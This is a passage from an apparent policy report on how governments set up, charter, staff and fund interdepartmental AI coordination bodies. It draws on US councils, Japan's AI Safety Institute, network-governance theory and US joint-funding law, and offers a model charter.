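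A statute that creates a council but gives it few duties offers very little protection against such an order. Officials who want to shrink the council can keep a director and a mailing address and argue that the law requires nothing more. The National Association of Counties (NACo) put the council's membership at 20 federal agencies. NACo's *White House issues executive order shrinking the CDFI Fund* reported that a government-wide funding act became law the day after the order and continued the council's $4 million. Congress was still paying for a body that the president wanted to reduce to its legal minimum.

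The money did not keep the secretariat at work. On 14 April an official from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, became the council's acting director. The next day all 13 staff went on administrative leave, and according to reports at the time, the council was expected to continue with one or two employees. These details come from *U.S. Interagency Council on Homelessness Staff Placed on Administrative Leave* (2025), published by the National Low Income Housing Coalition. The coalition campaigns on housing and opposed the cuts, but its account of the leave agrees with Michigan Public's.

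GAO's *U.S. Interagency Council on Homelessness* (2 October 2026) reported that the staff had since returned and were awaiting direction. Bureaucracy Times' blog post about that report, *The Court Brought Them Back. Nobody Told Them What to Do* (2026), attributes their return to a federal court. According to the blog, GAO found that the council had not met since December 2024 and that 14 of its 19 member agencies had not answered a request to name a contact. The staff had also received no direction on policy or priorities. The blog is a weaker source than GAO, and its count of 19 members differs from NACo's 20.

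If the blog's account is right, the court restored only part of what the council needed. An order to take employees back doesn't make 14 departments respond to them, and a secretariat can't hold a council meeting without members. Full staffing was one of the healthy signs in the earlier example of a new chair's check, but here the restored staff had no working council to serve.

The council last met in December 2024, before Trump took office in January and about three months before his order. Members may have stopped engaging when the government changed. But a three-month gap would be normal for a council that meets quarterly, so meetings might have resumed without the order. By October 2026 the gap was about 21 months, far too long for busy schedules to be a convincing explanation.

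### Comparing the councils

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council makes a useful comparison, because it stopped meeting at about the same time with far less legal protection.

| | Interagency Council on Homelessness | Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of Congress, 1987 | No charter; permanent forum since May 2021 |
| Membership | About 20 federal agencies | Components of one department |
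| Staff | 13 in April 2025, all then put on leave | 3 of 10 authorised posts filled in February 2026 |
| Start of gap in meetings | After December 2024 | Late 2024 |
| Explanation for the gap | None from the council; later, an order to shrink it | Other priorities, according to officials |
| Meetings resumed | Not by October 2026 | August 2025 |

The Pentagon's council resumed without a charter, in a department that still wanted AI and under one Secretary. The homelessness council had a law, a budget and eventually its staff, but the president had called for it to be cut to the minimum. In these two cases, the attitude of those in charge seems to have mattered more than the founding document. However, the homelessness council still exists because of its statute, and a later government could use it without passing a new law.

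Two councils are too few to establish a general rule. Both gaps overlapped the same change of president, so comparing them cannot show whether a handover alone would have stopped either council. Both councils are also American, and both were reviewed by GAO. Auditors tend to look at bodies in trouble, so GAO would have little reason to write about a council that met every quarter for 30 years without incident.

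A list of famous, long-lived coordination bodies would include too many survivors. A body that lasts for decades leaves annual reports, evaluations and former directors who give interviews, while one that lapses after 18 months may leave only a web page. Examples picked by hand from histories will therefore over-represent survivors, and those picked from audits will over-represent failures, so neither source can provide a survival rate.

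Research programmes should be used as models with particular caution. A programme that divides a research budget among departments gives each of them a reason to attend every year, because a department that stays away may lose its share. AI safety committees seldom have money to distribute. They mostly ask members to contribute staff time and information, so the burden that made a department hesitate to write the shared checklist remains. If a research programme has lasted 20 years, the money may be the reason, and copying its charter without its budget might achieve very little.

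A better study would follow every interdepartmental committee that a government set up in a particular year, including the forgotten ones, through its minutes. Lewis could do this for agencies because the manual lists their endings. Committees rarely leave such a record, because they can stop without anyone signing anything.

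## Choosing a legal basis and writing the charter

The legal basis of a coordination body determines who can formally abolish it, but even a body that is hard to abolish can stop meeting. Founders therefore also need to think about the charter, which determines what happens in that case.

### Statute, executive order and administrative charter

A legislature can create a coordination body by statute, a head of government or cabinet can do it by order or decision, and departments can do it themselves by adopting an administrative charter. The United States has used all of these methods for AI.

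A statute takes the longest to set up a body. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021, required the Secretary of Commerce to set up the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. The department announced the committee later that year, according to ITPro's *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee*. GAO dates the committee's founding to April 2022, and MeriTalk dates its first meeting to 4 May. The committee first met 16 months after the Act became law and four months after its first report was due.

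An executive order can take days. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) on 4 October 2026, headed by the director of national intelligence. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* named three other members and said the Force had 120 days to produce a report. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by 8 November the White House was describing the Force as formally established. The formalities therefore took no more than five weeks.

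A president can revoke an order just as quickly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 placed over 100 requirements on federal agencies, by GAO's count. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order lasted less than 15 months, which is less time than the Act's advisory committee took to hold its first meeting.

Departments can change these bodies as fast as presidents can, with less publicity. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing. The centre has since changed its name again. A federal advisory committee on the responsible use of AI in government began work around October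 2024, and its members received a termination email on 25 February 2025, according to The Fulcrum.

The methods also differ in the duties and funding they secure. The 2020 Act required an interagency committee to write a strategic plan for AI research by January 2023 and update it at least every three years. The committee also had to propose a coordinated budget every year and report on spending to Congress within 90 days of the president's budget request. These duties require departments to request money together, but Congress still has to appropriate it. An executive order can impose similar duties while it is in force, but it cannot appropriate money. An administrative charter may include a budget figure, but the host department can spend less.

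| | Statute | Executive order or cabinet decision | Administrative charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to found | Months or years | Days or weeks | Days to months |
| Who can end it | The legislature | The head of government or cabinet, including the next one | The departments that adopted it, or a minister above them |
| Duties | Last until the legislature changes them or they expire | Last as long as the order | Last as long as members agree |
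| Money | Only if the legislature also appropriates it | None of its own | Whatever the host department chooses to spend |
| Main weakness | The executive can leave seats empty and call no meetings | A new government can revoke it on its first day | A change of minister or priorities can end it quietly |

A statute protects a body less in a parliamentary system, where the government usually has a majority in the legislature and can repeal the law. Repeal would still need a public debate, which may be enough to deter a minister who would have cancelled a charter by email.

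Legal duties also don't guarantee compliance. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies so that they would fully carry out federal AI requirements. By July 2025, the agencies had implemented four.

### Which of GAO's ten groups were active

In September 2025 GAO listed ten executive branch groups with a role in overseeing federal AI or advising on it. Four of them have a basis in statute:

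- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which dates from 1976;
- the AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, the government's procurement and property agency;
- the National AI Initiative Office;
- the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee.

Presidents set up two of the six bodies directly. A 1993 executive order established the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level forum, and Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in January 2025. The other four began as committees or working groups within the White House science structure. The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence began in 2016, and the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise and a working group on AI research followed in 2018.

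None of the ten groups was founded under Executive Order 14110. This fits the idea that bodies with another legal basis outlast a revoked order, but the list is poor evidence that the groups were working. GAO described them mainly from laws, orders, charters and websites, and did not report when they met. Officials at OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency management, declined to meet the auditors, though OSTP sent written comments.

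Some of the descriptions look out of date. The machine learning subcommittee was still responsible for including AI in federal efforts to increase workforce diversity. Yet according to the House Science Committee, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's AI risk framework. Probably nobody had revised the subcommittee's charter since the change of government. A 2019 executive order also still required the Select Committee to advise a council on American workers that, according to OSTP, no longer existed.

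Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. OSTP was clearly active, since it led the work on the AI Action Plan. The President's Council of Advisors was also given work. According to ABC News, the White House said in November 2026 that Trump had commissioned a report from the council on the risks of AI.

The Select Committee is harder to judge. It appears to serve as the interagency committee that the 2020 Act requires, because the Act allowed OSTP to designate an existing committee and the two have the same co-chair arrangement. If so, it is responsible for updating the research plan. Counting three years from the original deadline, the update was due in January 2026. That month, the House Science Committee still described an April 2025 request for public comments as the latest step towards a new plan. The update would be due later if the previous plan came out late, so the delay may have been small.

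By July 2026 the National AI Advisory Committee appeared dormant, or close to it. It had issued eight recommendations in October and November 2023 alone, according to the web page *National AI Advisory Committee*. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* reported that on 28 January 2025 the committee voted for ten priorities for the new administration, including a fully staffed National AI Initiative Office. On 22 July 2026, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a web page from NIST, the standards agency that supports the committee, listed no scheduled meetings, although the charter requires at least two a year. Readers had to email for the names of members. The committee may have met during the previous 18 months, and NIST was still accepting nominations and had added the AI Action Plan to the subjects the committee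 might cover.

GAO's list of ten groups also leaves out an important coordination body, the Chief AI Officers Council, which brings together the officials in charge of AI at each agency. GAO recorded that an April 2025 OMB memo required OMB's director to convene the council by July 2025. It may have left the council out because it searched for groups in laws and executive orders, and this requirement came from a memo.

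### Does the legal form decide how long a body lasts?

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, argue that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". Most of their study concerns North Carolina's AI policy, but the claim rests on a few cases from the US federal government, the European Union and Canada. Those cases are all about what people can learn or challenge when governments use AI, and none concerns a committee.

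The US cases don't support such a strong claim. A 2024 federal memo gave people notice that an agency was using AI, a way to opt out, human review and a right of appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. All these protections had the same legal form, so something else must explain why only some survived.

Gaikwad and colleagues also cite the inventories of AI systems that agencies have had to keep since a December 2020 executive order as an executive measure that persisted across administrations, but the inventories' survival can't be credited to the order alone. Congress passed a law in December 2022 that required them for five years, according to GAO's list of requirements, so they were already required by statute when the government changed in 2025.

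The foreign cases mainly show how long legislation takes. The European Union put its protections into law but then deferred the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. Canada's proposed AI and Data Act lapsed in January 2025.

The evidence for organisations is a little better, since Carpenter and Lewis found that a statute sharply lowered a US agency's risk of termination. But individual bodies vary widely. The National Science and Technology Council rests only on an executive order, yet it has lasted through five changes of president, all between parties. The statute Congress passed in 1950 to create the National Science Board protected the board's existence but did not protect its members from dismissal. In April 2026 they received emails dismissing them with immediate effect, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing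 the National Science Foundation*.

The content of the 1993 order may matter more than its form. It set up a general forum that each president could fill with their own committees, as Trump's first administration did in 2018. Executive Order 14110 set out one president's policy on AI, so his successor had a reason to revoke it. Founders who have to rely on an order could therefore limit it to functions any government would need and put the policy in a separate document. However, the 1993 order stands out because it survived. Presidents have revoked many others, some of which probably also set up useful general forums.

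A coordination body's legal form determines who must act to abolish it and how publicly. It has much less influence on whether the body does any work while it exists, which depends on whether current leaders have a use for it.

### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan and South Korea both chose statutes. Japan's AI Promotion Act establishes the AI Strategy Headquarters and gives it recurring work on a national plan. South Korea's AI Basic Act also places legal duties on companies. Their continuing questions about the rules should give officials a reason to keep talking to one another even when ministers lose interest. It is too early to know whether either law will keep coordination going.

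India has so far set up its AI coordination bodies without a statute. Its IT ministry announced an inter-ministerial body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, on 16 April 2026 and an expert committee to advise it two days later. An unnamed ministry official said that both were purely advisory and had no independent statutory authority, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation*. The government founded them about five months after its AI guidelines recommended such bodies in November 2025.

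The official added that India might still pass an AI law. If it does, the government could follow the route the US Select Committee seems to have taken, starting administratively in 2018 and acquiring statutory duties in 2021. This route gives founders a working committee within months and lets legislators see which duties departments actually perform before they draft a law, but there is a risk that the law never passes.

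### Clauses that make a lapse harder

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council lapsed without a charter, but a charter is not always enough to keep a body active, because many charters depend on somebody choosing to act. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), for example, is careful in some places and weak in others.

The charter sets a minimum of two meetings a year, but a designated federal official must call or approve each one and approve its agenda. The president can request more, but the chair and members have no power to call one. A better clause would have members fix the year's dates in advance, so that meetings happen unless someone cancels them, and would require the secretariat to call one if too long passes without a meeting. A small group of members should also be able to call one, since the secretariat may be short of staff. For a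 body that meets quarterly, 120 days is a reasonable limit, because it allows about a month's delay. Under that rule, the gap in the Pentagon council's meetings that began in late 2024 would have triggered a meeting by the spring of 2025.

The charter should say which post in each department holds the seat. A named person will move on, and a phrase such as "a senior representative" lets departments send increasingly junior people without breaking a rule. Deputies should be welcome, but they need written authority to commit their department in order to vote.

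A fixed quorum can stop a body with vacancies from making decisions. The earlier hypothetical body had twelve seats and a quorum of eight. If every seat is filled and each member attends with a probability of 10/12, a meeting has a 96 per cent chance of reaching quorum. With three seats vacant, eight of the remaining nine members have to attend, and the chance drops to 54 per cent. The advisory committee's charter avoids this by counting only current members without a conflict of interest. A majority of the nine filled seats would be five, which raises the chance to 99 per cent. The quorum also needs a lower limit, or a body that had shrunk to three members could make decisions for twelve departments.

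When a chair leaves, a coordination body needs an immediate substitute and a deadline for appointing a permanent successor. The advisory committee's vice-chair takes over automatically, but the Secretary of Commerce has no deadline for appointing a new chair. Temporary arrangements can last a long time, as at the US AI testing centre. Its director left within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was still acting director in November, ABC News reported.

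An escalation clause covers disputes that members cannot settle. Without one, the chair tends to keep moving the dispute to the next agenda, and directors stop coming to hear the same argument. The clause should name the person who decides and set a deadline.

Public reporting lets outsiders notice when a coordination body becomes inactive. US law requires committees of outside advisers to publish notice of their meetings at least 15 days ahead, but it exempts committees made up only of federal officials. An interdepartmental body therefore has to set its own rule for announcing meetings. The NIST consortium on AI safety, set up in 2024, grew from about 200 member organisations to about 280. Yet NIST published no records of its meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Outsiders could not tell whether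 the consortium was active until NIST relaunched it under a new name.

The purpose clause should describe the work and avoid political labels. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, Eastern Eye reported. A body set up to share reports of failures in automated systems can ignore a change like that, but one set up to carry out a named strategy may have nothing to do once that strategy ends.

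A charter also needs a review date, when someone outside the body examines its work while it continues to operate. This is milder than an expiry date. The advisory committee's charter, for example, ends four years after its September 2024 filing unless someone renews it.

### A short model text

This text would suit a body of twelve departments. The numbers should change with the body's size and pace of work.

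1. The body exists so that member departments can share information about failures and risks in AI systems, agree common methods for testing them and settle overlaps between their rules. A reference to any policy includes the policy that replaces it.
2. The holder of the post listed in the annex, at director level or above, represents each department. A deputy may vote with written authority to commit the department.
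3. The body meets at least four times a year. At the last meeting of each year, members set the dates for the next. The chair may postpone a meeting by up to 30 days.
4. If 120 days pass without a meeting, the head of the secretariat calls one within 14 days. Any three members may also call a meeting.
5. A majority of the filled seats, and never fewer than five members, makes a quorum. No decision commits the money, staff or legal powers of an absent department without its written consent.
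6. If the chair leaves, the vice-chair, who comes from a different department, takes over at once. The head of government's office appoints a new chair within 60 days.
7. If members fail to settle an item at two consecutive meetings, the secretariat sends each side's position, on one page, to the minister named in the annex. The minister decides within 30 days.
8. Within 30 days of each meeting, the secretariat publishes the date, the departments and ranks present, the decisions and any overdue actions. If 120 days pass without a meeting, it publishes that fact and the reason.
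9. In the third year, a reviewer from outside the member departments publishes an assessment of the body's work, and the head of government's office replies in public within 90 days.

Clauses 4 and 5 can conflict because a meeting called under clause 4 may not attract five members. The meeting is still worth calling because the secretariat must then publish a list of who attended.

If the body has a statute, clauses 4 and 8 belong in it, because members could quietly drop them from a charter when they become embarrassing. The quorum, the ranks and the number of meetings are better left in the charter, where members can adjust them as the work changes. If there is no statute, the ministers of the member departments should sign the charter themselves, so that an official who wants to ignore it has to explain why to a minister.

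## Placing the leadership and the secretariat, and paying for them

Even if a charter requires four meetings a year, somebody has to write the papers, follow up on overdue actions and pay the people who do this work. These jobs can easily fall to whichever department proposed the coordination body, and they are hard to move later because that department by then has the files, the staff and the contacts.

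### Three ways to run a group of departments

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) compares three ways of running a network, defined as three or more legally independent organisations that work towards a common goal. The members can run it together, one member can lead it, or a separate office can exist only to run it. That office may be a single person, or a director and staff who answer to a board of members.

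They proposed that the best choice depends on how widely members trust one another, how many there are, how far they agree on the network's goals, and how much the work needs skills that individual members may lack, such as settling conflicts or monitoring quality.

| | Members share the running | One member leads | A separate office runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread | Low overall, but centred on the leader | Moderate, with members monitoring the office |
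| Number of members | Few, probably under six to eight | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for shared skills | Low | Moderate | High |
| Likely problem | A few members burn out | Others lose commitment | Members find the office bureaucratic |

The number of members determines how many relationships they have to maintain. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so twelve departments have 66, while a central office needs only 12 links, one to each department. Suppose each link takes two hours a month on each side. If the departments run the body jointly, each spends 22 hours a month on contact, for a total of 264. With a central office, each department spends 2 hours and the office spends 24, for a total of 48.

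The number of possible relationships grows roughly with the square of the membership, which is steep but slower than the exponential growth Provan and Kenis described. Doubling the membership from 12 to 24 raises the number of pairs from 66 to 276. Provan and Kenis based their limit of six to eight members on research into small groups, and groups of that size have 15 to 28 pairs.

The arithmetic exaggerates the advantage of a central office, because many pairs of departments have little to discuss. Defence and agriculture ministries, for example, may rarely need to talk about AI. A central office is also a single point of failure. If one department in a shared arrangement stops responding, 55 of the 66 pairs can still work together, but if the office stops, all 12 links fail. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council had this weakness because it relied on one small division, where most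 posts were later empty.

As a compromise, the office could handle agendas, papers and follow-up while each department keeps direct contact with the two others whose work is closest to its own. These contacts would add 12 links, for a total of 24, and would remain if the office closed.

Sharing the work of running a committee has another problem. Provan and Kenis expected members to be keen at first, then tire as the work took up more of their time. A few would end up doing most of it, become frustrated, and gradually take control. An AI committee that starts by rotating its tasks could therefore end up with an unofficial lead department, without a mandate or money for the role. Choosing a leader openly would at least let the other members set conditions.

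A twelve-member AI body's size and need for testing skills point towards a separate office. But an economy ministry that wants companies to adopt AI quickly may agree on little with a regulator that wants stricter testing, and low agreement points towards a lead department. Provan and Kenis expected an arrangement to work less well the more it departed from the conditions that suit it, but they did not say which condition matters most. Founders therefore have to judge which mismatch to accept.

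The theory rests on earlier research and the two researchers' own observations, and their article did not test it. A later review of the empirical literature, *Modes of Network Governance Revisited*, found that researchers had adopted the theory's vocabulary over the following 15 years, but concluded that it still needed testing, particularly on when, how and why to use these structures. The theory also concerns independent organisations, so a lead department with cabinet backing may need less trust than it suggests.

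### The centre of government or a lead department

The main choice in placing a coordination body and its leader is between the centre of government, meaning the offices that directly serve the head of government or cabinet, and an ordinary department with its own policy area.

The centre has authority. An official from a cabinet office can ask a minister's staff why a paper is late and expect a reply, and can take a dispute to someone who can settle it. The centre also has less of a stake than most departments in who regulates what.

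Its senior officials have limited time, though. Suppose a prime minister's office handles 40 cross-departmental subjects, and its senior officials can hold meetings on ten of them each month. If each subject gets an equal turn, AI gets a meeting every four months, which is about the 120-day limit in the model charter. A crisis elsewhere could easily cancel one meeting and double the gap to eight months.

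A body at the centre of government may also depend more on the current head of government, though the New Deal data on closeness to the president were too inconsistent to settle this.

A lead department is usually more useful in daily work because it can supply specialists, a budget and officials who will still be working on AI after the prime minister has moved on. Provan and Kenis noted that a lead organisation also brings standing with outsiders. But it may concentrate on its own needs, so that other members become less committed. It may also lack particular skills the group needs and be reluctant to pay for them.

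Members of an AI body can suspect almost any lead department of bias. They may think an economy ministry will put industry first, a security ministry will treat every issue as a threat, or a data protection authority will reduce everything to privacy. Even an unfair suspicion does damage, because a department whose AI system has failed will hesitate to report it to a rival that could use the failure in the next argument over budgets or powers.

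A chair can test the suspicion by counting the agenda items that came from each department. If the host department proposed 20 of the year's 40 items, it supplied half the agenda with one-twelfth of the seats. That might be reasonable if it does most of the government's work on AI. The other departments have a better reason to complain if they proposed 30 items and only 20 reached the agenda.

Founders can also divide the roles, with a chair from the centre of government and a secretariat in a department or agency. The charter should then require the head of the secretariat to take instructions on the body's work from the chair, not from the host's minister. Members should approve the yearly work programme, and everyone, including the host, should receive papers on the same day. Without such rules, the host can influence decisions by reading the drafts first.

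Provan and Kenis argued that a network run jointly by its members can adopt either of the other arrangements as it grows, but that it has fewer options once it has a leader or an office. A charter could therefore ask the outside reviewer in the third year to consider whether the secretariat is in the right place.

### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan has divided the roles in this way. Its government founded the AI Safety Institute in February 2024, and the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (31 March 2026) describes the structure and its difficulties.

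The Cabinet Office and the relevant ministries set policy on AI safety, and the institute studies evaluation methods and standards in line with that policy. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy and receives reports on the institute's plans and results. Below it, a steering committee chaired by the institute's director considers projects. The secretariat is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). The economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee the IPA but do not lead the council.

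Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including those for foreign affairs, defence, health, agriculture and transport. The published list has 13 names because it lists the National Security Secretariat and the National Cybersecurity Office separately, while the institute's chart counts them together under the Cabinet Secretariat. Five other organisations are partners: the IPA itself, the research institute RIKEN, and national institutes for informatics, communications technology, and industrial science and technology. If these 17 participants coordinated directly with one another, they would have 136 pairwise relationships to maintain.

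This is close to the separate office that Provan and Kenis described, in which a board of members handles strategy and the office's director runs operations. But Japan's director also chairs the steering committee that considers the institute's own projects, so the ministries' independent check on the institute is mainly the council above it.

In March 2026 the secretariat had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in six teams: strategy and planning, frameworks, technology, security, standards, and the use of AI. Only the strategy and planning team had coordination with government agencies among its listed tasks, and it also handled relations with companies, international coordination, project management and general planning. If the teams were of equal size, about five people did all this for 12 ministries and agencies. The rest of the secretariat mostly ran surveys, wrote guides, tested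 tools and worked on standards.

This technical work can help members directly. In March 2025 the institute published a summary of known attacks on AI systems, and the communications ministry's subcommittee on AI security adopted it as reference material. The institute also held a study session where it presented research to its member ministries on how US companies manage AI and cybersecurity risks.

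The institute's report describes guides, forums and working groups in detail but gives no meeting dates for the council or the steering committee, so it is unclear how active the ministries are.

#### Several information policies and several layers

The Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a "virtual organization". It brings together many organisations, so it has to work across different information management policies and IT environments. It also says that its "multi-layered" governance makes it hard to respond flexibly and promptly.

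The institute gave no examples, but a researcher at one partner might be unable to open a test report on another partner's system, or might need permission to send it to a ministry. If each organisation applies its own rules, the strictest rules effectively apply to any document that all of them need to see. Founders could avoid some of these problems by having every member sign one agreement, before the work starts, on how to classify, store and share the body's documents.

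Each layer of committees can add delay. If a steering committee meets monthly and the council above it meets quarterly, a question that needs both waits two months on average, even if each body settles it at the first opportunity. Half a month of that is spent waiting for the committee and a month and a half for the council. The longest wait is four months. These frequencies are hypothetical, but the institute says that companies replace AI products monthly or quarterly, so an answer could arrive after the product in question had been replaced.

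A body can decide faster by letting the director settle smaller matters alone and by assuming a member agrees if it has not objected in writing within, say, ten working days. Both measures reduce the ministries' control. Busy members will sometimes miss the deadline and end up agreeing to something they dislike, so decisions that affect a member's money or legal powers should still need its explicit consent.

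#### What has changed since March

Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) dated 1 July show the same 12 ministries and agencies, the same five partners, and both committees, so the layers that the institute complained about are still there. The secretariat's chart now has three teams instead of six, covering strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The host agency's English name is now the Innovation Platform Agency, though it keeps the initials IPA and one slide still uses the old name.

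The planned expansion is harder to track. In December 2025 the Japanese cabinet adopted a basic plan on AI that called for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately. The institute still had about 30 people in March, and the July slides don't give a staff number. The institute estimates that the US centre and the EU AI Office have about 60 staff each and the British institute about 200, so doubling would bring it level with the US and EU bodies.

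More staff may not make the institute faster, because its tasks are growing too. It plans to build a facility for evaluating advanced AI models, collect information about AI incidents for government agencies, and give technical support to investigations under Japan's AI Promotion Act. In its report, the institute contrasts its position with the British approach of placing an institute within a ministry to unify policy and technical decisions. The British arrangement probably removes some of the layers in Japan's, but it also gives one ministry more control over what the institute studies.

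### Ways of paying for a secretariat

A secretariat can have its own line in the national budget, draw on its host's budget, or collect contributions from its members. Each method gives different people the power to stop the work.

A body with its own budget line doesn't have to ask departments for money every year. A fiscal year 2026 spending bill in the U.S. Congress set aside $21 million for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that examines the national security risks of foreign investments. The money would remain available until spent, and the chair could transfer it to member agencies with the approval of both houses' appropriations committees.

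That last power could change departments' incentives. If a central fund paid for 17 of the 20 staff-days that the checklist in the earlier example took, writing it would be worthwhile for the department. Doing the same for one checklist from each of the twelve members would take 204 staff-days, about one official's working year, so even a small fund could make a difference.

A separate budget line is also an obvious target for cuts, and it can't make departments cooperate, as the US homelessness council showed.

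The simplest method is for the host to pay, because this needs no negotiation and no new legal authority. It works while the host values the body, but when money is short, the host will compare the secretariat with its own programmes, and the other members have no vote on the result. If the host committed in writing to a number of filled posts, and could change that number only after giving the members six months' notice, they would at least have time to look for another source of funding.

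Pooled contributions spread the cost and give every member a reason to ask what it is getting, but they can also collapse. Suppose a secretariat costs $900,000 a year and twelve departments value it at different amounts, from $70,000 to $180,000 in steps of $10,000. Together they value it at $1.5 million, well above its cost. But an equal share is $75,000, so the department that values it at $70,000 leaves. The other eleven then owe about $82,000 each, so the department that values it at $80,000 leaves too. The remaining ten owe $90,000 each, which is the most that the least interested of them is willing to pay.

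The arrangement is now very fragile. If the secretariat had cost $910,000, each remaining department's share would have been $91,000 and a third department would have left. Each departure would then have raised the share above what the next department was willing to pay, until none remained. Real departments negotiate and rarely calculate this strictly, but a shared fund can still fail when its members together value the work at far more than it costs.

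Charging each department in proportion to the value it receives would solve the problem. With a total cost of $900,000, each would pay 60 per cent of what the secretariat is worth to it, between $42,000 and $108,000, and none would have a reason to leave. Departments would be tempted to understate that value, so the formula has to use a measure they can't easily adjust, such as their total staff. Three-year commitments would also prevent one bad budget from starting a chain of departures.

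### US limits on joint funding

In the United States, a shared fund of this kind may be unlawful. The starting point is section 1346 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, which generally bars agencies from spending public money on commissions, councils, boards and similar groups, or on lending staff to them. It exempts groups that a law authorises, and it lets an agency pay the expenses of an interagency group that does work of common interest and includes one of the agency's representatives. Representatives receive no extra pay for serving.

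That permission dates from 1945. Congress later restricted it, apparently because of evidence that agencies had abused joint funding, according to GAO's memorandum *B-147637-O.M*. GAO audits agencies and also issues legal decisions on federal spending. The restriction, which appears in yearly spending laws, bars the use of appropriations to finance an interagency board, council, committee or similar group unless the group has "prior and specific statutory approval" to receive money from more than one agency. GAO's 1986 decision *B-219742* dates this wording to 1982.

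A statute that only creates a coordination body may therefore not be enough. Founders who want several departments to contribute should have that written explicitly into the statute.

GAO applied the restriction to small sums too. *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Funding of Federal Executive Boards* (1986) concluded that the commission could not pay part of the cost of an awards banquet hosted by a Federal Executive Board, one of the regional groups that coordinate federal offices outside Washington. But a later decision under the same number, *B-219742* (1987), concluded that supporting such a board was lawful if only one agency paid.

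The boards have since gained an exemption. It appears in the wording that the U.S. government printed in its budget appendix for the 2024 fiscal year, and in a Senate bill for 2026 reproduced by Bill Sponsor. The Senate bill also contains several other exemptions:

- Members of the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board may each pay a share of its administrative costs.
- Agencies may jointly fund specific projects, workshops and studies that serve the purposes of the National Science and Technology Council.
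- Agencies may transfer money to the General Services Administration for management work across government, up to $15 million for coordination and related activities on priority goals and $17 million for other initiatives.

The exemption for the National Science and Technology Council could help AI coordination, because the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence began in the same White House science structure. Agencies might be able to share the cost of a workshop on testing methods, for example. The exemption's wording covers specific efforts, so it is less clear that agencies could use it to fund a permanent secretariat.

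The General Services Administration fund supports work that the director of the Office of Management and Budget approves after consulting designated interagency groups. The bill names six, including the councils of chief financial officers and chief information officers. It leaves out the Chief AI Officers Council, but the list is open, so the director could presumably add it. Agencies still could not move any money until 15 days after the director notified the appropriations committees.

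Bills can change before they become law, and Congress can alter the restriction every year, so founders need to read the spending act in force. If the restriction applies without an exemption, twelve agencies cannot each give $75,000 to a secretariat, but one agency can give the whole $900,000. The rule makes it easy for Congress to see who is paying. It also pushes bodies without a suitable statute towards a single lead department, which then pays the full cost and has the strongest claim to set the agenda.

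Section 1347 of title 31 also bars an agency that has existed for more than a year from paying its expenses from general funds without a specific appropriation or legal authorisation. If an agency takes over substantially the same duties as an earlier one established by executive order, the year is counted from when the earlier one began, so renaming a body does not give it another year. Lawyers would have to decide whether a committee with no staff of its own counts as an "agency".

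### Finding staff and keeping them

Funding alone may not be enough to staff a secretariat. The Japan AI Safety Institute says it has difficulty recruiting because AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make this worse. To double its staff from 30 to 60 in a year, it would also have to replace people who leave. If one in five left during that year, it would need to hire at least 36 people, or three a month.

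One way around pay limits is to let people keep another job. Akiko Murakami, director of the Japan AI Safety Institute, is also group chief data officer of the insurance company Sompo Holdings, according to the institute's slides. This can bring in someone whom a civil service salary would not attract, but it also divides that person's time and creates possible conflicts of interest. The coordination body should therefore publish a director's outside posts and name a deputy who takes over whenever a decision could affect the other employer. Part-time appointments shared with a national research institute raise fewer conflicts, but they add little to the total supply of specialists.

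Secondment, the temporary loan of an official from one department to another body, avoids recruitment. A secondee knows how the home department works and whom to call there. But the home department chooses whom to lend, and it may send the person it can most easily spare. It may also recall a good official during an AI incident, when the secretariat needs that official most. In the United States, section 1346 specifically mentions lending staff, so founders there should get legal advice before relying on secondment.

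Frequent staff changes use up much of a small office's time. Suppose a secretariat has six secondees on two-year terms and each newcomer needs four months to learn the job. Three newcomers arrive in an average year, so the office loses 12 of its 72 staff-months, or a sixth of its capacity. Four-year terms would halve the loss, but fewer officials would agree to be away from their home department for that long, especially if their promotion depends on managers there.

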